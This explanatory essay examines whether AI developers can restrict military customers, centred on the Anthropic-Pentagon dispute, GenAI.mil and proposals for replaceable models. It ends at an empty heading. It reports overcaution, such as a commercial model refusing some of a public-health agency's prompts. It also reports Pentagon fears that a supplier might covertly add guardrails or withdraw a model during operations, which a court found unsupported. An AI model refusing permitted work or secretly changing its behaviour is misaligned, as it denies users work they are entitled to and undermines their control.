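# Can AI developers restrict military customers, and what happens when governments build their own models?

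## How armed forces obtain and run AI models

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) models for office work, logistics, intelligence analysis and target selection. The most capable models come from private companies that built them for the general market, and some of those companies forbid certain military uses in their contracts. Can a developer restrict what a military customer does with its model in practice, and what happens when a government builds its own? The best-documented evidence comes from the United States, where the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) buys from several AI companies at once. The same questions apply to any state that buys or builds such models.

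### Models, weights and usage policies

Most of the models at issue are large language models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), described them as systems that learn patterns in language from massive datasets and generate outputs resembling human responses. Given access to tools such as a database or a web browser, a model can also work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps without waiting for further instructions. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time.

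A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips and a lot of money, but copying the finished weights is cheap because they are computer files. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help, and can train it further to change its behaviour.

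Developers limit the use of their models in several ways. The court's order lists three that Anthropic applies to the ordinary commercial version of its model, Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions, runs software that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and has a usage policy that contractually prohibits certain uses. When a model refuses a request, the cause is usually its training, and refusals can obstruct work that the developer is willing to support. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that commercial Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

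Usage policies differ between customers. The policy that covered Claude's military use in January 2026 was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include an any-lawful-use clause in every contract through which it buys AI services. The clause lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, with no further limits from the supplier.

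### Four ways to get a model

With hosted access, the customer sends requests to a model that runs on computers controlled by the developer or its cloud partner. The developer or partner holds the weights, can see the requests unless the contract or technical design prevents it, and can change or withdraw the model. OpenAI presents its work on the Pentagon's classified networks as an arrangement of this kind. It argues in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that its limits are more enforceable than those in earlier agreements because the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI's safety software stays in place, and OpenAI staff with security clearances remain involved. Outsiders can check little of this. The Pentagon has released an amended contract but blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts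 Reveal*.

A delivered copy is a model installed inside a secure network run by the customer or a contractor. The customer or contractor holds the weights, the developer cannot see the requests, and the model does not change unless the holder alters it or installs a new version. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security users, in this way since March 2025. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to the model once it is installed, so the usage policy is a purely contractual limit. A new version of Claude goes into service only after cloud companies and the Pentagon have run their own tests, which Anthropic does not supervise.

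An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually under a licence. Users hold the weights themselves, so the developer sees none of their requests, and any user with enough skill can retrain the model. Meta opened its Llama models to US defense partners in late 2024 (Maginative, *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models*). The chipmaker Nvidia, now one of the Pentagon's suppliers on classified networks, has also released an open-source series of language models (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

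Finally, a government's own staff or laboratories can train a state-built model. The government holds the weights, decides who sees the requests and can change the model as it likes. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, recalled that about 80,000 people in the Pentagon used generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration, and that what it had were "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The Pentagon then moved to commercial models. Mazol was praising those models when he made the remark, and he did not compare their quality with that of the earlier ones.

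A customer can also ask a supplier for a special version, which blurs the line between buying and building. One contract text for OpenAI's work provides for "OpenAI Mission Models", designed for national security and with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) published that wording after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says that the phrase came from a Pentagon draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the executed contract omits it. The Pentagon says that no active contract with OpenAI contains it. The February 27, 2026 version still has the heading about mission models, but all the text beneath it is blacked out, so the public record doesn't show what OpenAI finally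 agreed to. By OpenAI's own account, though, the Pentagon did ask for minimal refusal rates. Because refusals result from training, a large enough customer can try to negotiate for a model that refuses less.

### From developer to military user

Military users usually reach a developer's model through other companies. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) pointed out that contractors need accreditation to provide software for high-security government work. Few companies have it at the higher levels, and a developer without it needs an accredited partner.

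The arrangement that Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024 shows how a model can reach government users through several companies. Anthropic, the developer, supplied Claude. Amazon Web Services, the cloud company, supplied the computers and a managed service for running the model. Palantir, the integrator, built Claude into its own data analysis platform, inside an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, a Pentagon grade that covers classified material up to one level below top secret (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Analysts in defense and intelligence agencies used Claude through Palantir's software.

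Sometimes the cloud company sells the model itself. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025), Microsoft won approval to offer services based on OpenAI's models at the highest security classification, months before OpenAI received its own Pentagon award in June 2025.

When a military gets a model through other companies, the developer's usage terms have to pass through those companies too. The companies whose platforms supplied Claude to the Pentagon were the ones that agreed to Anthropic's military usage policy. Such limits depend partly on an intermediary that did not write them and has an incentive to please a large military customer.

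Palantir's main military product is the Maven Smart System, which combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. Its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports these figures and adds that the department raised the contract's ceiling above $1 billion in 2025. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that a wider licence for the Marine Corps took effect on October 1. These figures cover all of Maven, which contains much besides language models, so they show Palantir's reach as an integrator but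 are weak evidence of how heavily commanders rely on any one AI developer.

### The July 2025 agreements

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the company that made the Grok models and has since merged with SpaceX. Each award was worth up to $200 million and was for "agentic AI workflows", which are chains of tasks that AI agents carry out (CDAO, 2025). Albon (2025) observed in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the announcement did not specify which missions the work would support.

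In 2026, The Intercept obtained over 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted. The companies were to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in fields from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They were also to give the Pentagon access to their best language models. Much of the rest of the contracts concerns advice. All four companies agreed to comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI and to brief officials on how well frontier models perform and where the technology is heading. Their engineers and policy experts would join tabletop exercises, which simulate real-world situations. The contracts also call for "risk forecasting", in which a company predicts the dangers of coming models, including its own. Google's extra duties included seminars on responsible AI and briefings on how adversaries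 use AI.

The department could also give the companies test datasets for military tasks, briefings on operational missions and threats, and its plans for future AI adoption. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables that the government has redacted. OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations.

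Two researchers who commented on the papers were critical. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, sees a conflict of interest in letting companies report on the risks of their own products, and thinks their forecasts so far rest on little evidence. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge, thinks such close integration casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. Her doubt is reasonable, but the papers don't settle it, since a company can place engineers with a customer and still hold it to a ban. They do show that the Pentagon was buying expertise along with software, which gives suppliers some leverage because expertise is harder to replace than software. The Pentagon kept much of that leverage for itself by buying from four competitors on similar terms.

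### GenAI.mil

Most military users of commercial AI use it through GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said then that other models would soon follow. Approved versions of ChatGPT and Grok became available on August 31, 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that all three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. The work is mostly clerical and involves planning documents, policy, logistics and travel forms.

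The platform has grown fast. The War Department counted over 1.3 million users by May 1, 2026, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put the figure near 1.7 million at the start of July. Later counts conflict. On September 22, Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, about half a million of them nearly every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more than 2 million users in a single week. Mazol's total was probably out of date, because it is lower than that weekly count and matches the July figure. On either count, more than half of the department's workforce has tried the platform.

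Mazol also said that frontier models would spread to the secret and top-secret networks. Harper reported that Stanley worries about the computing power this will take and wants models of "the right size and scope and shape" for each job. If the Pentagon moves routine work to smaller models, a replacement for any of them will not have to match a frontier model.

### Why the two questions belong together

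When a developer forbids a use that a government badly wants, the government can still go ahead if it has an equally good model from another company, an open-weight model that is good enough for the task, or a model of its own. It then only has to spend time and money on switching. The ban is effective only while switching would be a serious setback, either because the developer's model is clearly better than the rest or because important military software depends on it.

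In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems and must be kept out of them. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". It said it was building an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on a single supplier.

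When a military has many AI suppliers, each supplier's limits have less force, though all of them could still insist on the same limit. If the government builds its own model, suppliers can no longer set limits on it, and the only restraints are the government's own rules, the law and other states. The Pentagon has not yet built such a model, and one obstacle is its lack of secure computers. According to Harper, Mazol said that the department cannot use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data, and he is asking Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a programme in which the government would own the data centers and contractors would run them.

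## The case for letting developers set limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued about them by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The fullest case so far for letting a developer limit a military customer is in those emails, Amodei's public statement of February 26, 2026, and the company's court papers.

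Both prohibitions are narrower than they may sound. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) defines fully autonomous weapons as those that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei accepts partially autonomous weapons of the kind both sides use in Ukraine. The other ban covers mass surveillance inside the United States, and he supports lawful foreign intelligence work. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its appeal against the supply-chain-risk designation, calls the bans "two narrow contractual restrictions".

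Defenders of such limits rely on four arguments, and not every argument supports both bans.

### The developer knows where its model fails

Amodei's case against autonomous weapons rests mainly on reliability. He reasons that a developer learns from training and testing what its model can do, that today's models still make mistakes, and that a mistake by a weapon with no human in control can kill soldiers or civilians. He concludes that Anthropic may withhold Claude from that use, because it will not "knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". In a January 15 email, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes, he told the Pentagon that his proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". He denied that he was second-guessing its expertise in running operations.

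The worry has a technical basis. A language model picks each output by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce two different answers, and some answers are wrong but sound confident. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) explains this and adds that the company has never trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. A source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* said that testing whether a metal can withstand a given heat is much easier than testing a model, because AI companies don't fully understand how their models will respond in some situations, or why.

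The admission that Anthropic never tested Claude for this use both supports and weakens the argument. The ban rests on a lack of evidence, which is a good reason to keep an untested product out of a weapon but also a reason to start testing. Amodei says he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability and that it did not accept. The Pentagon also has relevant knowledge, because it tests each version of Claude before putting it into service and knows far more than any AI company about conditions in battle.

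A harder problem is that being able to estimate a risk doesn't qualify a developer to decide whether to accept it. Axios describes a weapon that could destroy a swarm of dangerous drones almost instantly, with a small chance that it would also fire on a civilian flight. A developer can help estimate that chance, but whether it is worth taking depends on what the drones would do otherwise and how much weight civilian lives should get, and Anthropic has no special expertise in either. So the reliability argument gives a developer good grounds to warn its customer, but grounds to refuse only where the risk is so plain that selling would be reckless, which is roughly what Amodei believes about autonomous weapons now.

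By its own terms, most of this argument lapses when models improve. Amodei writes that frontier systems are not reliable enough "today" and that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". The complaint has the same qualifier, "at least at present". If trials showed that a model made fewer targeting errors than trained soldiers do, this argument would favour lifting the ban. Amodei's point that autonomous weapons also need proper oversight and guardrails, which don't exist yet, would still apply. If those include rules about who may launch such a weapon and who answers for its errors, improving the model will not create them.

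The surveillance ban needs a justification beyond the model's unreliability. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A better model could avoid that mistake, but it would also be better at surveillance.

### The law has not caught up

Amodei's justification is that the law predates powerful AI. US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model can combine them into a picture of any person's life, automatically and at huge scale. Anthropic adds in its complaint that Congress could not have imagined these techniques when it wrote the surveillance laws. If that is right, a use can be lawful even though no legislator ever considered it, and a supplier has reason to refuse that use until the law addresses it.

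This is also why the any-lawful-use clause did not satisfy Amodei. He told Michael that US law does permit domestic surveillance, so the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). People outside the company also worry about scale. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (Nazzaro, 2026) quotes David Bader, a professor who thinks frontier AI "fundamentally changes the surveillance calculus".

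The factual premise is strong, but the argument from it to a developer's ban is weaker, because a gap in the law does not settle who should fill it. Gilad Abiri, a law professor who admires Anthropic's resistance, raises this objection in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), arguing that whether AI should pick bombing targets is a matter for legislatures, treaties and democratic publics, and should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". The same reasoning applies to surveillance.

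Amodei's claim that mass surveillance is legal "only because" the law lags behind also assumes that Congress would forbid it after examining it properly. Some members of both parties oppose warrantless purchases of data, but Congress might still leave the purchases legal after studying them. The argument from outdated law would then fail, and Anthropic would have to rely on its other claim, that mass surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values". That may well be true, but it is a moral judgement, and a government can fairly ask why a supplier's judgement should prevail over that of elected representatives.

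The argument for developer limits is stronger if they are a stopgap. Congress can overrule a company's ban with a statute, and the government can use another supplier in the meantime. A surveillance system that agencies depend on would probably be harder to undo than a ban, which favours waiting until the law is settled.

### A seller may choose its terms

Freedom of contract is the simplest of the four arguments. A seller may decide what to offer and on what terms, and a buyer who dislikes the terms may go elsewhere. A limit on use is therefore a contract term like any other, and a developer who insists on one is not giving anyone orders. Anthropic fully accepts the buyer's right to go elsewhere, saying in its brief that if the two sides cannot agree on how to work together, "then they should not work together". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

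Secretary Hegseth unintentionally supported this point. At a meeting on February 24, he told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them and who "would never hold any veto power" over it. If those vendors could do the work, Anthropic had no veto either. The Pentagon was also the one asking for new terms. According to Anthropic's brief, the company has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy, and the Pentagon used Claude under both bans without objecting until September 2025.

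The argument's strength depends on whether the military can buy from another developer. In February 2026 Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified systems. A senior official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government applications. So for a while Anthropic's terms worked somewhat like a veto. The Pentagon's agreements with eight other companies, announced in May, mostly answer the objection that it had no alternative.

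Freedom of contract would also protect a supplier who forbids something most people want. It would cover a developer that banned missile defence, for example, or one whose religious owners wouldn't let military clinics use its model to advise on contraception. The argument doesn't depend on whether the restriction is wise or popular, so anyone who uses it to defend Anthropic has to defend those suppliers as well. Anthropic's lawyers seem comfortable with this. Their brief cites *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, the 2014 case in which the Supreme Court let a company with religious owners refuse to cover certain contraceptives in its employees' health insurance. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group joined by several allies, argued that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards, a protection that would not depend on public approval either.

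Groups with very different politics seem to recognize that the principle could protect them too. The American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and a group of Catholic moral theologians filed in support of Anthropic's request to suspend the designation. By April 22, nobody had filed in support of the government in that court.

A developer who relies on freedom of contract has to disclose what its model will refuse to do, because a buyer can't walk away from a term it has never seen. According to Lawfare's summary of the government's position, officials feared "undisclosed guardrails" that would put into effect the company's "private view of morality" and endanger troops and civilians. But the district court found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and the two bans at issue were in writing and under open negotiation.

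### People who build a tool share responsibility for its use

The remaining argument is about conscience. People who supply a tool knowing how others will use it contribute to the result, and nobody should knowingly contribute to a grave wrong. So developers, and the engineers who work for them, may decline to supply a model for uses they believe are gravely wrong, even if those uses are lawful. Amodei drew on this argument when he wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's request. The company also told the court that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

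The limits of this responsibility are hard to define. Abiri, citing several news reports, writes that US Central Command used Claude inside Palantir's Maven for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes on Iran. Neither of Anthropic's bans covers such work as long as a person decides to strike. But if builders share responsibility for what their tools help people do, Anthropic's engineers bear some responsibility for those strikes.

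Amodei answers that the Pentagon "makes military decisions" and that Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was blunter at a staff meeting in March, telling employees that they might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." Techdirt's *Anthropic stories* quotes the remark from a partial transcript and treats it as a bigger problem than any contract language. Accepting responsibility for kinds of use but not for individual operations is at least practical, because a developer can judge a kind of use in advance but cannot follow what a delivered copy of its model does. Still, the fact that developers can't see how a copy is used doesn't show that they bear no responsibility for that use.

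Another problem is that a rival will supply whatever Anthropic withholds, as Amodei conceded when he offered a smooth transition to another provider. The conscience argument still holds, because someone can reasonably refuse to take part in a wrong that will happen anyway. But in that case the refusal mainly protects the company's integrity and does very little for the people under surveillance.

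### Two narrow prohibitions

Even people who accept that developers may set limits disagree about how much to withhold. Anthropic bans two uses and almost nothing else, and some critics think that is too much and others too little.

Pentagon officials object even to two bans. The senior official who spoke to Axios said that there is considerable grey area around both categories and that the military can't negotiate individual cases with a supplier. Michael told Amodei that the guardrails were "just not workable" and that "There is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive". In *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Albergotti (2026) reports that Michael was outraged in early December by Amodei's answer to a hypothetical question about incoming hypersonic missiles. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders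 had said at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic denies that it ever sought an approval role. That dispute may never be settled, but Michael has identified a real weakness in flat bans. Sooner or later there will be an emergency in which the developer would want to make an exception, and somebody will then have to grant it.

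Other critics think Anthropic forbids too little. Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026), which firmly sides with the company against the Pentagon, calls its guidelines "modest". Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026) says that keeping a human in the chain of decisions before a lethal strike only "partly" addresses the danger to democracy. Abiri makes a more specific criticism about the "constitution" Anthropic published in January 2026, which encourages Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The document covers the general-access models, and Anthropic told *Time* that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it.

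These critics can also cite Anthropic's longer list of bans. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* describes an arrangement in which selected government bodies may analyse foreign intelligence, while the company keeps its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, domestic surveillance and the design or use of weapons. By early 2026 it had offered to permit the Pentagon far more uses. The two remaining bans may be the ones Anthropic cared about most, but bargaining is part of the reason only two remain. The surveillance ban also protects only Americans, though a model can piece together the lives of people in other countries just as easily.

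### Lawful use with the developer's safeguards

On February 27, hours before the Pentagon's deadline, OpenAI's Altman suggested in a television interview that his company and most of the field shared Anthropic's red lines. He said of Anthropic's staff, "I think they really do care about safety", according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). But OpenAI took another route, announcing its own Pentagon deal soon after Anthropic lost its place. The deal accepts lawful use and relies on technical safeguards that OpenAI can keep in place because access is hosted.

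The reliability argument supports this approach more than Anthropic's, because a developer that still runs the model has a chance to notice and correct failures. This approach also avoids holding the military to a private rule stricter than the law. But it does little about outdated law, because where the safeguards follow existing law, the military can still use the model for surveillance that is legal today.

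In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of the messaging about them "just straight up lies". He was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer, so his word is weak evidence, but outsiders can't check OpenAI's account either. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman replied indirectly, saying it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. That charge fits Anthropic poorly, since the Pentagon had accepted both bans before the dispute began, though it would be fair against a company that changed its terms with each administration.

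### Refusing military work

A developer could also decline to sell to armed forces at all, but the best-known employee letters of 2026 mostly asked for less. "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter from staff at Google and OpenAI, urged both companies to keep refusing permission for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. These are Anthropic's two limits. The Decoder counted about 225 signatures early on, and by March 10 there were nearly 900. More than 100 Google AI employees separately asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to set the same limits for Gemini.

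One argument for developer limits is that the buyer can go elsewhere. The open letter called on rival companies to "stand together", and if every frontier developer had done so, the Pentagon would have had no other supplier of that quality. That would have undercut the argument, though people who defend limits as a matter of conscience should still welcome such an outcome.

Two other letters went further. In one, a coalition asked Google, Microsoft and Amazon to "reject the Pentagon's advances" and to tell workers about their contracts with the Department of Homeland Security and the immigration agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. In the other, sent in late April, more than 600 employees from Google's DeepMind and Cloud divisions asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified AI work because workers could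 not know how the military was using their technology on classified networks (Quartz, 2026). They named autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but said their concern "extends beyond" both.

The Google letter follows the responsibility argument more consistently than Anthropic does. If builders are responsible for how others use their work, and secrecy prevents them from finding out how it is used, then the cautious choice is to avoid classified work. That would still allow unclassified military work such as GenAI.mil.

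Amodei rejects a general refusal to work with the military. He writes of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, and on that view a careful developer who withdraws leaves the military with worse models or less careful suppliers. The letter did not persuade Google's management either. The company had left Project Maven after a staff revolt in 2018, but within days of the 2026 letter it was on the Pentagon's list of suppliers for classified networks.

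## The case for leaving limits to government and law

Many people who share Anthropic's worries about surveillance and autonomous weapons still think legislatures, rather than a company, should set the limits by passing new laws. Pentagon officials agree that suppliers shouldn't decide, but they think existing law and the chain of command already restrain the armed forces well enough.

### The any-lawful-use memorandum

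The Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a January 9 memorandum from Secretary Hegseth, is mostly about speed. He describes military AI as a race and wants the newest models in service within 30 days of public release. He tells the department to treat slowness as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't fully behave as people intend. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive requirements that don't come from a statute.

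Under a heading that contrasts "Hard-Nosed Realism" with "Utopian Idealism", Hegseth writes that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gives his acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put the any-lawful-use clause into every contract for AI services. He doesn't argue for the clause separately, but the rest of the memorandum suggests the argument that, if delay is the main danger, a supplier's list of forbidden uses is one more cause of it. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads the wording as covering technical safeguards too, since a model that refuses a lawful request also limits a lawful use.

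In the same paragraph Hegseth bars models with ideological "tuning" and orders benchmarks for objectivity. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that in October the Pentagon gave its buyers guidance on President Trump's directives about "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". So the department accepts conditions on how a model behaves but wants to set them itself.

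### Accountability to voters

In February, Emil Michael told reporters that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and the Pentagon complies. Letting one company add policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" would therefore be "not democratic", he argued (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, goes further and says that anyone who wants defense companies to go beyond what the law requires in choosing their customers wants a "corporatocracy", with executives in "de facto control over U.S. foreign policy" (Angelo, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, 2026).

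The case for leaving limits to government is more persuasive when considered apart from Trump and Hegseth. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) imagines a more normal administration in 2029 whose supplier, such as xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. People who admire Anthropic's bans might find those refusals intolerable. He adds that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then dictate which missions it could fly. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but they have no say in who runs Anthropic or Lockheed.

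One reply, made in a Lawfare column, is that Michael's account of democracy gives the job of setting limits to Congress. Congress has set few rules about which military uses of AI are acceptable, and the any-lawful-use clause is a secretary's order that Congress never voted on. The government also hasn't generally treated sellers' terms as an affront. It most often buys AI as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026).

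The F-35 comparison works against a supplier who tries to control a product after selling it. It is weaker against one who states its terms before the sale, because the buyer can still refuse. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes. Accountability to voters justifies that choice, but punishing the supplier requires a further argument. Rozenshtein accepts the Pentagon's right to choose but rejects the punishment, writing that "Neither side gets to conscript the other." Daniel Castro, a technology policy analyst, similarly warned that the threatened penalties would turn a negotiation into "coercive leverage", according to ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026).

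### Commanders who cannot stop to ask

Michael's other argument is practical. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that when he took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, he found "25 pages of terms and conditions", including a ban on using Claude to plan strikes. He then put scenarios to Anthropic. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a base at night while the soldiers sleep, and only an automatic laser can react in time. Another was the hypersonic missile attack, with 90 seconds to respond. By his account, Anthropic offered an exception each time, which worried him. "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military will need, he said in a podcast quoted in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. A department of three million people can't list every exception in advance, and an officer under attack has no time to ask a supplier for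 permission.

Michael also feared that a supplier might withdraw its model during an operation. After the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir how Claude had been used. Michael took the question as a hint that Anthropic might pull the software or add a guardrail if it disapproved. Anthropic calls that account false. The district court, apparently referring to the same exchange, noted that Michael had identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to it.

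The government's lawyers have since emphasized trust more than any particular incident. One of them, Sharon Swingle, told an appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In September the court's majority accepted a version of this argument. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform functions the department "deems contractually authorized and necessary", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. By using the word "deems", the majority lets the customer's own reading of the contract determine whether a supplier is being obstructive.

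Michael's scenarios are good evidence against 25 pages of prohibitions but much weaker evidence against two prohibitions. Both scenarios involve shooting down machines, and the parties could write a standing exception for missile and drone defence that requires no phone call. Unforeseen cases would remain, but anyone who writes limits in advance faces that problem, so it counts against a statutory ban on autonomous weapons as well as a supplier's.

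### Decision sovereignty

An academic version of the Pentagon's complaint came in March from Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They define decision sovereignty as the capacity of a state, or its authorised military, to keep control of six things:

- which kinds of model output may inform which operations
- how tasks pass between models, backups and human reviewers
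- when a model changes version
- what the system refuses to do and when it sends a case to a superior
- what records exist for later review
- who gives final approval

The definition is stricter than requiring a human "in the loop". An officer may approve every strike and still choose only from options that a supplier's model has produced, without knowing what the model left out or refused to evaluate. Wei and Shu would say that the officer has formal authority within limits the supplier helped set.

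They describe five ways this can happen, none of which requires bad intentions. A supplier can build restrictions into the model or its terms. It can update the model, which may change the errors the model makes and the requests it accepts. It can suspend access or raise the price, and the possibility of either gives it bargaining power over a customer that has organised its work around one model. It may also know things about the model that the customer doesn't, so that nobody in the military can reconstruct why an answer was missing. Finally, staff can gradually get used to what the model will and won't do, and start to treat the supplier's policy as normal practice.

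Their remedy is to make models replaceable. The state would own a layer of software between the models and the people who act on their output, and that layer would hold the rules, the logs and the approval steps. Each model's output would arrive in a common format, so the military could swap one model for another without rebuilding everything else. They propose that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. In his memorandum, Hegseth similarly orders programme managers to insist on systems whose components they can replace "at commercial velocity". In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) prefers the simpler route of having the government hold a model's weights, and argues that it then no longer depends on the vendor's policy.

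Wei and Shu offer a useful vocabulary but little evidence. Their paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and it only outlines their proposed design, which is based on their own method whose details they keep secret. They leave it to future research to measure how well a military copes with a change of model. They also treat the state as a single actor. Moving control from a supplier to "a state or authorized military institution" doesn't settle whether Congress, the courts or the secretary should hold it, which is what the second group cares about most.

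The design doesn't clearly favour the Pentagon either. Wei and Shu say that a model's output must never directly trigger the use of force, and that a designated person or institution must approve it first. Taken literally, that would rule out some of the automatic defences Michael wants. It also comes close to Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons, though the state would impose it. If the Pentagon did make its models replaceable, one supplier's bans would do it little harm, so it would have less reason to forbid them.

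### Who says what is lawful

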